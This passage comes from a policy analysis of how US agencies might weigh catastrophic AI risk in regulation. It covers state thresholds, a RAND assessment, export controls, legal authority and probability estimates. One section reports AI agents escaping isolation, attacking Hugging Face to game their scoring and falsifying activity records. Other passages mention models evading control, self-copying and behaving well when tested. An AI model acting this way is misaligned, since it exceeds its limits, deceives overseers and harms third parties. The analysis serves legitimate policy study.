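The first version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for human harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The amended law lowers it to "more than 50" and keeps the same general categories of conduct, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

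Ten million deaths is 200,000 times the states' figure of 50. Much of the gap exists because the tests have different purposes. The states' tests determine what AI developers must disclose and report, so it makes sense to include fairly small disasters. A provision in Circular A-4 would tell agencies when to supplement their usual methods. If OMB adopted the figure of 50, an agency writing a ferry-safety rule might have to produce a catastrophe analysis, even though ordinary methods handle ferry accidents well.

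OMB could still use California's list of conduct. The list would help an agency identify loss of control from what a system does, without deciding whether the system has hostile intentions.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the tests to five cases that an agency might have to classify.

| Case | Phillips-Robins | The 2022 Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed pandemic kills 30 million people | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model's conduct is on the list |
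| A system escapes but does little damage | Only if it could go on to kill tens of millions | Only if it could go on to do harm on the Act's scale | Only if it creates a foreseeable, material risk above the threshold |
| People gradually lose influence, with no deaths | No | Arguably | No |
| A failure kills 5,000 people | No | Arguably, if critical infrastructure fails | Only if the model's conduct is on the list |
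| A model is safe alone but dangerous in large numbers | Yes, if the combined harm could be large enough | Yes, on the same condition | Probably, if one incident involves listed conduct |

An AI-designed pandemic easily passes the size tests, but it could result from misuse or loss of control, and it falls under both pandemic policy and AI policy. Agencies could therefore count the same risk reduction twice. Suppose one agency requires laboratories to screen orders for dangerous genetic material, another requires AI developers to test their models, and each rule alone would halve the risk. If the rules work independently, together they cut the risk by three quarters, but adding the reductions from two separate analyses would imply that they eliminate it.

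The effect of the AI rule also depends on what is stopping potential attackers. Willis and colleagues point out that attackers need the physical means to produce a weapon as well as the knowledge of how to make it. If equipment is the main obstacle, restricting an AI model's advice may prevent few attacks.

**An escaped system that does little damage** may still count as a catastrophic risk because of what it could do. Under Phillips-Robins's test, a program that can only spread between computers would not qualify, but a model that could also help design pathogens might, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. California addresses part of this problem through reporting. According to *California’s SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, developers must report critical safety incidents, such as harm from losing control of an AI agent, so that the government can intervene before they become catastrophes.

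The tests differ most clearly on **a gradual loss of human influence**. Governments and companies could hand over decisions to AI systems for 30 years, until nobody could take them back, while people stayed healthy and well fed. This would fail Phillips-Robins's test because it causes no deaths, and California's because there is no single incident. Yet Phillips-Robins also lists technologically enabled authoritarianism among future catastrophic risks, even though a dictatorship could last for centuries without killing tens of millions of people.

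The 2022 Act may cover a loss of control over society's decisions, because that loss could set back civilisation. Willis and colleagues interpreted the Act to include slow harms. They also discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider definition of existential risk, which includes outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Sherman's June 2026 House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would cover AI capable of causing "widespread loss of human oversight or control" of critical infrastructure or essential government functions, with no minimum number of deaths.

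If OMB wanted to include such losses, it would need to distinguish them from ordinary delegation, such as letting an autopilot fly an aircraft. The best test is probably whether the delegation can be reversed. An airline can switch off the autopilot and keep flying, but a government may be unable to stop using an AI system if no official still knows how to do its work.

An AI system that mismanaged a regional power grid during a cold spell might kill thousands of people. This could count under the 2022 Act because of the infrastructure failure. California's definition might exclude even 5,000 deaths if they came from a simple malfunction, but it would include 51 deaths from a chemical attack planned with a model's expert help. Phillips-Robins's test also excludes the blackout, but this matters little because agencies have records of past blackouts and can value the deaths with the usual VSL.

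An AI model could pass a safety test of a single copy and still cause a disaster when many copies run at once. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and a company runs a million copies that fail independently, the chance of at least one incident that year is about 63%. Copies that communicate may be more dangerous, because they can divide a task that none could finish alone. An agency should consider how many copies a rule would allow to run and whether they could work together.

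### What the 2024 assessment found

The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked a federally funded research centre operated by RAND to help with the assessment that the 2022 Act requires. The resulting study by Willis and colleagues does not necessarily represent the Department's official views.

The researchers reviewed unclassified studies of AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each threat, they examined how a disaster could happen, what it could do, whether the risk was likely to change over the next decade, and how good the evidence was. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's environment.

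One of their measures of a global catastrophe was more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which they took from a paper submitted to the United Nations. They thought this measure was too narrow to use alone because it seemed to leave out gradual harms and did not count the collapse of governments. It also fits awkwardly with some familiar problems, such as cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year although civilisation has continued.

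The Act asks for estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, according to PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required*. Willis and colleagues gave likelihoods where they thought it feasible, but did not centre the study on them. They had too little evidence for several of the threats, and doubted that asking experts for estimates would help much with very new ones. They also thought that comparing probabilities alone would hide important differences between threats such as an asteroid and a nuclear war.

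Their main conclusion about AI was that it amplifies other risks. It has no destructive physical force of its own, so it would have to cause harm through people, machines, weapons or disease. A malicious person could use it to cause a catastrophe, or it could influence critical systems in ways that conflict with human goals. For nuclear war, for example, they thought the least likely route was an AI system launching a weapon that no human meant to launch. They thought AI was much more likely to contribute to a human mistake, such as by giving a commander a false warning of an attack.

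The study expressed more doubt about AI taking over from humans. It found no compelling evidence that this could happen within 30 years, and considered the likelihood over a longer period, such as a century, unknowable. Even if people lost control of a very capable system, the study found it unclear how the system would cause a global catastrophe. It also found inadequate evidence that AI's effects on other risks would lead to a global catastrophe within the study's time frame.

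These conclusions were highly uncertain. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling. They expected AI risks to grow over the following decade but could not say with confidence by how much. They did not suggest ways to improve response and recovery after an AI disaster because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

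Asteroids and volcanoes were much easier to assess. Researchers estimate from the geological record and observations of space that an object about 3 kilometres wide hits Earth roughly once every 10 million years. They put the annual chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about one every 15,000 years. These figures are uncertain, but they are based on events that have happened many times.

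AI has no comparable record. The risk depends on how developers build systems and where people use them, and both can change within a few years. Because AI would act partly through other threats, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, an analyst must also account for the uncertainty about those. Unlike a volcano, AI also has benefits to weigh against its dangers, since it can reduce some risks, for instance by helping researchers detect asteroids or respond to disease.

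An agency could reasonably cite the study to show that, as of 2024, experts had not established a clear route to an AI takeover. The agency should not cite it as proof that the risk is small. The researchers had too little evidence to support that conclusion, and they reviewed it before AI agents became as capable as they were by 2026.

RAND's later work gives loss of control more prominence. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists it with cyberattacks and bioweapon misuse as a potential catastrophic harm. In September 2026, RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* introduced a paper by stating that a growing number of experts think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is possible. Neither work repeats the 2024 comparison of the six threats.

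### Federal action since the assessment

Under the 2022 Act, the first assessment report was due to Congress by 23 December 2023 and later reports are due every ten years, so the next deadline is in late 2033. An agency that waits for the next report could be using a 2024 account of AI for most of a decade. The Act also calls for a strategy to protect civilians after a catastrophe and an exercise to test it, but neither would show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

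Some proposals in Congress would produce newer evidence. Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, would have the Secretary of Defense review catastrophic and other significant risks from the department's own use of advanced AI. The draft bill that Axios described would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI and to write plans for addressing risks before releasing new models. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could affect the California and New York rules.

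Agencies could learn from incident reports how often AI systems act outside their instructions and how quickly people regain control, even if no reported incident came close to a catastrophe.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

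OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scoring worked. Agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and some also falsified small parts of their own activity records.

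The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. Their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. They did not investigate earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except what the report noted.

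The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, so this was not misuse. Faulty tasks and weak isolation contributed, but the agents were also misaligned, because they pursued a passing score in ways their operators had not intended. METR's account of their motives does not suggest hostility towards people. It is less clear whether they were uncontrolled. They acted outside their limits for several days, but the activity declined after many of their runs ended, and METR does not show that OpenAI could no longer shut them down.

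The intrusion was far too small to count as a catastrophe under any of the tests, although California's list of conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks. It is still evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. To cause one on its own, an AI system would probably have to act outside its instructions, get around technical limits, avoid detection and gain access to something that could do enormous harm. The July agents did the first two and made some progress on the third. Together they also did things that they could not have done alone, so the danger from large numbers of agents is no longer just hypothetical.

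How much the Hugging Face attack should change an agency's estimate depends on what the agency believed before. An analyst who already expected AI agents to evade restrictions learned less from it than one who thought this happened only in fiction. The attack surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, who calls it a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and says it might be the last one people get.

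Sceptics can reply that a break-in during a hacking test is weak evidence about human extinction. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit software, gave some of them impossible tasks, and failed to keep them apart. Better-designed tests and stronger barriers might have prevented the episode. SC Media UK quotes the investigators' finding that the agents "had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers", which hardly suggests they could defeat humanity. The agents' pursuit of high scores also gives no reason to think they would try to kill anyone.

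This reply fits two of the views of AI that the Federation of American Scientists describes. People who consider AI overhyped expect the limits of current systems to persist. People who see it as a "normal" technology accept that its effects may be large, but think humans and institutions will remain the key actors. They would treat the July incident mainly as a failure of security and management that calls for better safeguards.

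The sceptics are right that the incident does not show how an AI system would complete the hardest steps: obtaining the means to kill tens of millions of people, and continuing to operate while governments tried to stop it. Their other arguments are less reassuring. Later models may misread their situation less often, and companies will also make mistakes when they deploy AI outside tests. A system can also endanger people without aiming to kill them, if it pursues another goal without regard for their safety.

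An agency proposing stronger isolation for AI agents could therefore cite the July incident as direct evidence that the rule might prevent costly intrusions. To also count a lower risk of extinction as a benefit, it would need separate evidence or argument for each of the later steps.

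## Which agency actions raise or lower AI risk

A government can change AI risk by writing a safety rule, buying software, approving a power line or declining to enforce a regulation. Phillips-Robins distinguishes actions that aim to reduce a catastrophic risk from actions with another aim that happen to affect it. Officials who write a testing requirement for AI developers will think about disasters because that is their job, but those who approve a substation for a data centre probably won't, even though the computers it powers may train a more dangerous model.

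The legal form of an action matters too. Circular A-4 covers rules, but not grants, contracts, permits, enforcement decisions or executive orders. Combining the two distinctions gives four groups:

| | Mainly meant to reduce dangers from AI | Mainly taken for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules, which Circular A-4 covers** | Reporting duties for large training runs (proposed in 2024); licences for exporting AI model weights (2025) | Chip export controls; the repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule (2026) |
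| **Other actions, which it does not cover** | Voluntary model testing under Executive Order 14409 (2026); grants for AI safety research | Data-centre permits; federal purchases of AI; grants for more capable AI; the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (2025) |

Some of these actions fit more than one category. Chip controls, for example, are meant to preserve a military advantage over China, and they also make it harder for a hostile government to misuse advanced AI. An action's aim is also a poor predictor of its effect, because a safety measure can increase risk and a commercial one can reduce it.

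### Reporting duties for large training runs

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most US export controls, proposed the reporting duties in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model using more than 10^26 calculations, or planned to within six months. The same duty would apply to anyone acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 calculations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 calculations.

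The bureau would then send questions about the company's security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of any red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau was interested in tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find flaws in software or copy itself. Its definition of models of concern included those that could evade human control through deception.

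Such reports could lower AI risk by giving officials early warning. If one company found that its model had tried to copy itself during a test, officials could look for the same behaviour in other companies' reports. But the proposal did not allow Commerce to stop a training run, and it did not require any company to run tests. A company that didn't test for a behaviour would have no result to report, so the reporting duty might have discouraged companies from running tests that could embarrass them. The reports would also have put sensitive details of several companies' security in one place, where a spy might steal them. The bureau recognised that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for comments on how to store it.

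In its analysis, the bureau estimated that the reports would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits at the time. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the total cost would be $500,000 a year. The bureau put no dollar value on the benefits of the reports and did not estimate any reduction in catastrophic risk.

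The proposal was not exempt from OIRA review. The bureau classed it as "significant" under Executive Order 12866 and asked for public comments. It avoided a separate analysis of the effects on small businesses by certifying that only large technology companies could afford so much computing power.

A cost of $500,000 is far below the $100 million threshold for a full regulatory impact analysis, but benefits also count towards the threshold. If the reports cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000, their expected benefit would be $100 million a year, enough to require the full analysis. An agency that leaves out catastrophes when it classifies a rule may therefore never have to estimate them. LawAI's proposal for automatic review was meant to solve this problem.

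The bureau never finished the rule, which proposed reporting duties to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump had already repealed that order when DLA Piper's *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025) appeared.

### Chip export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

Training and running the most capable AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips. A country that cannot buy or make them will usually have weaker models, or fewer copies of strong ones. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on chip-making equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to make it harder for certain countries to produce advanced chips.

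These controls could lower AI risk by reducing the number of governments and companies able to build a dangerous model. They could also raise it, because a rival that has fallen behind may skip safety tests to catch up and may be less willing to negotiate limits on AI with the country that cut off its supplies. The controls could also shift development abroad, which would change the baseline for any analysis of their effects. It is unclear whether they lower risk more than they raise it, and the answer may depend on how far behind the rival is.

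The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before President Biden left office. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission and may be able to remove its safeguards.

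The bureau opened the rule by discussing what advanced AI might do. The benefits it described included better access to healthcare and education. The dangers came from malicious users, who might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, launch cyberattacks or carry out mass surveillance. The rule was therefore mainly a measure against misuse, and it would have done little about a US company losing control of its own system at home. For example, requiring a licence to ship chips abroad would not have changed how OpenAI isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

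Executive Order 12866, which governs regulatory review, leaves out most rules on foreign affairs but covers exports of non-defence goods, including commercial AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) marked the Diffusion Rule as significant under the order. However, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual requirement to take public comments first and from the ordinary law on court review of agency decisions. The bureau could therefore put the Diffusion Rule into effect on 13 January 2025, two days before publishing it, although companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

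An agency can weigh costs and benefits even when a rule's purpose is security. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed a rule on internet-connected vehicles from the same bureau and reported that the bureau had analyzed the rule's costs and benefits.

#### How a press release suspended the rule

Two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, even though Commerce was acting as if it were not.

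Commerce argued that its announcement was only the first step towards repeal. GAO agreed that the repeal was unfinished, but found that the decision not to enforce the rule was final and applied to every company the rule covered. The announcement was therefore itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect.

That Act defines a rule more broadly than Executive Order 12866, which covers only statements that an agency intends to have the force of law. GAO's decision therefore does not establish that Commerce owed OIRA an analysis. This leaves a gap in Phillips-Robins's proposed amendment to Circular A-4, which would make an agency consider catastrophic risk before repealing a safety rule. The agency could get much of the same effect by leaving the rule in place and not enforcing it.

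The repeal took much longer than the announcement. In the spring 2025 list of planned rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security labelled it "Other Significant", meaning that the agency considers the rule significant but does not expect it to exceed the economic threshold for a full impact analysis. That estimate seems low for worldwide controls on AI chips, since a change of just 1% in a $10 billion annual trade would be $100 million. OIRA announced on 26 February 2026 that it had received a final rule, renamed "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

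#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The bureau issued the formal repeal on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release, in an interim final rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the bureau removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The bureau also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would divert them.

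The new controls also address remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips may still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance.

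Nvidia's H100 chip, widely used to train AI since 2023, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would take about ten years to complete the 10^26 calculations that would have triggered a report under the 2024 proposal. The rule therefore restricts not only the training of the largest models but also Chinese companies' ability to run existing models on a large scale or train smaller ones.

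The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In the announcement, the bureau said the rule was meant to close a loophole in existing restrictions on sensitive technology, and did not mention loss of control. The rule's net effect on AI risk is uncertain because it limits who can use powerful chips but removes a safeguard on the models.

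### Tests, permits, purchases and grants

Agencies can take the remaining actions in the grid without the analysis that Circular A-4 requires for a rule.

**Voluntary testing.** Executive Order 14409, signed in 2026, provides for voluntary testing of AI models. Tests can reduce risk if they reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still fix it or delay the model's release. How much they help depends on who takes part. If testing halved the risk from each participating developer's models, but developers who refused accounted for half of the total risk, the programme would reduce the total by only a quarter.

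Tests can also give false reassurance. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the result may lead its developer to release it more widely than it otherwise would have. The 2024 proposal was weak in a different way, because it would have required companies to report their test results but let them choose which tests to run. A compulsory programme that set the tests would remove companies' choice over both whether to test and which tests to run, but it would probably need a rule, a cost-benefit analysis and a clear legal basis.

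**Data-centre permits.** A large data centre may need federal permits, for example if it affects wetlands or federal land. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the power equipment that serves them. Faster construction could raise AI risk by letting developers train more capable models before researchers know how to control them. It could lower the risk if the data centres would otherwise be built in countries with weaker security.

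A single permit will rarely have a noticeable effect. If a country builds 200 data centres and each adds half a percent of its current computing capacity, officials could reasonably dismiss each one as trivial, yet together they would double the total. Environmental law has long handled similar problems by asking agencies to consider cumulative effects. For AI risk, analysing the policy of faster permitting once would make more sense than adding a paragraph on catastrophe to 200 applications.

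**Federal purchases.** The government is a large customer, and it can set conditions for its suppliers that it cannot impose on everyone. In April 2025 OMB told agencies how to handle "high-impact" AI systems, which strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects and keep people in charge of oversight. A developer that improves its product to win a federal contract may well sell the improved version to everyone else.

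Purchases also make the government more dependent on AI. If ten agencies use the same model to process benefits, detect fraud and defend their networks, one hidden flaw could affect all of them at once. Regulations that set government-wide purchasing terms are subject to review under Executive Order 12866, but individual contracts and OMB's instructions to agencies are not such regulations.

**Research grants.** The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research programme on how AI models work, how to control them and how to make them harder to attack. Such research could reduce the risk from every developer that adopts the results, including those abroad. The government also funds research that makes AI more capable, and some projects make it both safer and more capable. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents, but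 it also makes them more useful to criminals and more profitable to deploy.

Executive orders can affect AI risk indirectly, through state governments. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump described US leadership in AI as a source of security and "dominance across many domains". The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force succeeded against a law such as California's, the federal government would lose some of the incident reports that could help it estimate AI risk. But companies would save money on complying with different state laws, and could spend some of it on safety. The order required no analysis of either effect under Circular A-4.

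### When the danger comes from doing nothing

In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore argues that the government's failure to act matters more than its actions. He thinks an agency could conceivably cause or worsen a catastrophic risk, but is far more likely to contribute to one by neglecting available measures that are worth their cost. He includes advanced AI among these risks.

Benefit-cost analysis does little about such neglect because OIRA mostly reacts to what agencies send it. Suppose Commerce has enough staff to write only one major rule this year, either a labelling rule with net benefits of $50 million or an AI security rule with net benefits of $5 billion. If it chooses the labelling rule, OIRA will check that analysis and perhaps suggest a cheaper label. Nobody has to calculate the benefits of the security rule, so the loss does not appear in any document. Better instructions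 in Circular A-4 would not change this, because the agency would never apply them to the rule it didn't write.

Courts also do little about agency inaction. An agency must gather evidence, answer comments and defend its reasoning when it issues a rule, but not when it does nothing. Judges can order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but Livermore says the burden on plaintiffs is so high that this power has almost no practical effect. People can also petition an agency for a rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), such a petition led the Supreme Court to hold that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. But courts usually defer heavily to an agency that refuses a petition, and AI has no equivalent of the Clean Air Act.

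Livermore gives three reasons why agencies are especially likely to neglect catastrophic risks. First, responsibility is often unclear, and he notes that no agency has taken the lead on advanced AI as the Environmental Protection Agency has on climate change. Second, most of the people a catastrophe would harm cannot vote in US elections because they live abroad or have not been born. Third, people tend to ignore very small probabilities and avoid thinking about frightening events that they feel unable to prevent.

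Livermore illustrates the problem of time with an asteroid strike that has a one-in-a-million chance each year. A politician can safely ignore it for a decade, but over 50,000 years the chance of at least one strike is about 5%. The example fits AI less well because asteroid risk stays about the same from one century to the next, whereas AI risk could change greatly within a single presidential term. Voters who see news of AI agents breaking into a company also have less reason to treat the danger as remote, and he acknowledges that people often overestimate vivid risks.

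### OIRA's attempts to start new work

OIRA has occasionally tried to influence what agencies work on. Under President George W. Bush, its head, John Graham, sent agencies about a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to consider particular actions. In one, he asked the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with trans fat labels on food. Livermore considers that letter perhaps the most successful. Others concerned off-centre car crashes and defibrillators in workplaces. Graham also sent a letter asking agencies to reconsider several dozen existing rules that OIRA thought imposed inefficient costs.

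President Obama ordered a broader effort, the regulatory lookback. Agencies had to review their existing rules, publish preliminary plans for changing them, take public comments and issue final plans. They identified several hundred changes, with promised net savings of billions of dollars. Livermore thinks both efforts probably produced or sped up some valuable reforms, but also took staff away from other work that might have been worth more.

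His proposed Catastrophic Risk Review would use the same approach to look for neglected dangers:

1. The President would order a government-wide review, led by OIRA with a group of experts from other agencies.
2. The group would identify catastrophic risks and possible responses, with at least one round of public comments.
3. It would compare the costs and benefits of the responses, including research funding and new laws as well as rules.
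4. It would send its recommendations to agencies and Congress, then repeat the review periodically once it had cleared the backlog.

Under Phillips-Robins's annual plans, each agency would report on the risks relevant to its own work. Under Livermore's review, a central group would start with the risks and then look for someone to deal with them, so it is more likely to catch a danger that no agency considers its responsibility. This is an advantage for AI. Suppose bank regulators, power regulators and the military each permit thousands of copies of the same model. Each could report that the use it permitted was safe, while the central group might notice that all the copies could fail together.

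The review would need money and staff. Livermore wrote in 2022 that OIRA was already overstretched, and it has since taken on reviewing rules from the independent agencies. The review's recommendations would also face the ten-for-one repeal requirement unless they were exempt or did not involve a rule. Livermore criticised the two-for-one requirement of Trump's first term because it did not direct agencies towards the greatest net benefits, and that criticism applies more strongly to the current requirement.

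### Whether agencies do too much

Many economists and legal scholars think the main danger is too much regulation. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek larger budgets and wider powers. Others point out that established companies may welcome regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. If this is right, agencies will propose every worthwhile AI rule without prompting, along with many bad ones, and OIRA's main task is to stop the bad ones.

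Livermore replies that agency heads do not earn more when their agencies' budgets grow, and that larger powers bring more controversy. Some appointees want to shrink their agencies. Companies that favour rules for their rivals also lobby against rules for themselves. An agency may spend years on a rule only for a court to strike it down. He thinks agencies sometimes do too much and sometimes too little, and that the subject determines which problem is worse.

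Critics of overreach have a good example in the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that an outgoing administration imposed before taking public comments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that American success in AI depends on spreading US models around the world, partly because developers learn from how people use them. If that is right, the rule endangered the US lead it was meant to protect.

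The reporting proposal supports Livermore's argument. It would have cost very little and applied to at most 15 companies, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose it and did not complete it before he left office. The November 2026 rule illustrates another part of Livermore's argument, that agencies do act when the White House wants them to. The bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule and directed its release. This pressure concerned competition with China, so it does not show that the White House would push equally hard for protection against loss of control over AI.

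Three rules are too few to settle which tendency is stronger, but they suggest that Livermore's argument should be updated for AI. He wrote that agencies were relatively unlikely to make catastrophic risks worse through their actions. By late 2026 the federal government was speeding up data-centre permits, using AI in its own work and challenging state AI laws. The benefits of these policies may outweigh their harms, but each could plausibly raise AI risk. Reviewers who looked only for missing safety rules would overlook them.

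The overreach argument also applies to Livermore's proposal. Officials whose job is to find catastrophic risks may become too ready to find them, and assuming even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can make almost any rule appear worthwhile. His requirement that every recommendation pass a benefit-cost analysis helps only if someone scrutinises that assumption. Public comments would provide some scrutiny. A group outside OIRA could provide more by checking the analyses, since OIRA would otherwise be reviewing its own recommendations.

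### What the law lets agencies do to AI developers

An agency needs authority from Congress to act, even if its analysis is convincing. No general federal statute gives an agency the power to license AI developers or require them to test their models before release. Agencies must therefore rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

Until 2024, courts gave agencies considerable room to do this. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and they must respect any discretion Congress has clearly given the agency, within the statute's limits.

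Suppose a 1970s law lets an agency regulate "hazardous consumer products", and the agency decides that this includes AI models. If challenged, it would now have to persuade a judge that its interpretation is the best one, whereas before 2024 it only had to show that the interpretation was reasonable. The major questions doctrine sets an even higher bar for the most important rules. Livermore warned in 2022 that *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court decision that expanded this doctrine, would make court rulings harder to predict and discourage agencies from acting.

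The 2024 reporting proposal relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Federal Register notice, the Act lets the President collect information that is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion" to administer it, including information for studies of whether US industry can support national defence. This kind of explicit discretion survives *Loper Bright*, but Commerce still had to connect each question to defence. It argued, for example, that the military needs reliable models and that the government must prepare for enemies who use AI to build weapons.

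That argument seems strong for questions about security and weapons, but weaker for the question of whether a model built only for shoppers might resist being switched off. Commerce could answer that the same model might later be used in military equipment. Either way, the proposal relied on a power to collect information, so an official who learned from a report that a model was dangerous would have needed another law to block its release.

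Export law gives the bureau more power, but over a narrower set of activities. The bureau can require a licence to send chips or software abroad, and can refuse to grant it. It has little authority over a model that a US company trains and runs at home. Remote access is a harder case, because a Chinese customer who rents a chip in Malaysia never takes possession of it. The November 2026 rule addresses this by controlling the chip's export to the data centre, based on what the exporter knows about how the chip will be used. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements are contestable.

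*Loper Bright* also applies less directly here because the Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export controls from that Act's provisions on court review. A company could still argue that the bureau had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it would find it harder to bring its case to court than a company challenging an ordinary safety rule. This gives an administration a reason to use export controls for AI even when they are poorly suited to the danger.

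The government needs less authority to set conditions on its own contracts and grants, or to offer voluntary tests, than to impose duties on private companies. These methods avoid many of the legal problems, but they do not reach a developer that does not want federal money and declines the tests. An executive order alone cannot bind such a developer, because the President also needs a legal basis for imposing the duties.

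A catastrophic-risk provision in Circular A-4 would not expand any of these powers. An agency could show that the benefits of mandatory testing would be a hundred times its cost and still lose in court because no statute allows it to require the tests. Under Livermore's review, such a finding could go to Congress as a proposal for a new law, whereas an agency following only the Circular would have no duty to propose one.

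## Putting a probability on AI catastrophe, or deciding without one

An agency with clear authority to issue an AI safety rule would still have to estimate what the rule would achieve. In a benefit-cost analysis, that usually means multiplying the harm from a disaster by the amount the rule lowers its probability. Some scholars think nobody can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe, which would make it a case of deep uncertainty. Others think officials rely on a probability whenever they choose a policy, even if they never write it down.

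### The case against using a number

The sceptics argue that for some events the evidence does not favour any one probability over another. If an AI catastrophe is such an event, any probability an agency uses to calculate the expected harm is arbitrary.

John Maynard Keynes gave the classic statement of this view in 1937. He wrote that for some events there is no scientific basis on which to form "any calculable probability whatever". His examples included a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. War broke out two years later, but we cannot infer from that what probability an official should have given it in 1937.

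The economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply the same idea to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots". They think that putting probabilities on such events misleads people, and that we can talk about these events only through stories. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a similar view from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call estimates of the risk from human-level AI "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate them.

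The philosopher Jon Elster concedes that an expert will give a number if pressed. For example, a political scientist could state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubts that anyone would act on that number.

These arguments are stronger for some parts of an AI catastrophe than for others. Researchers can measure how often an AI agent breaks out of a test environment by running the test a thousand times, but they have no comparable way to measure how often governments would fail to stop an escaped system.

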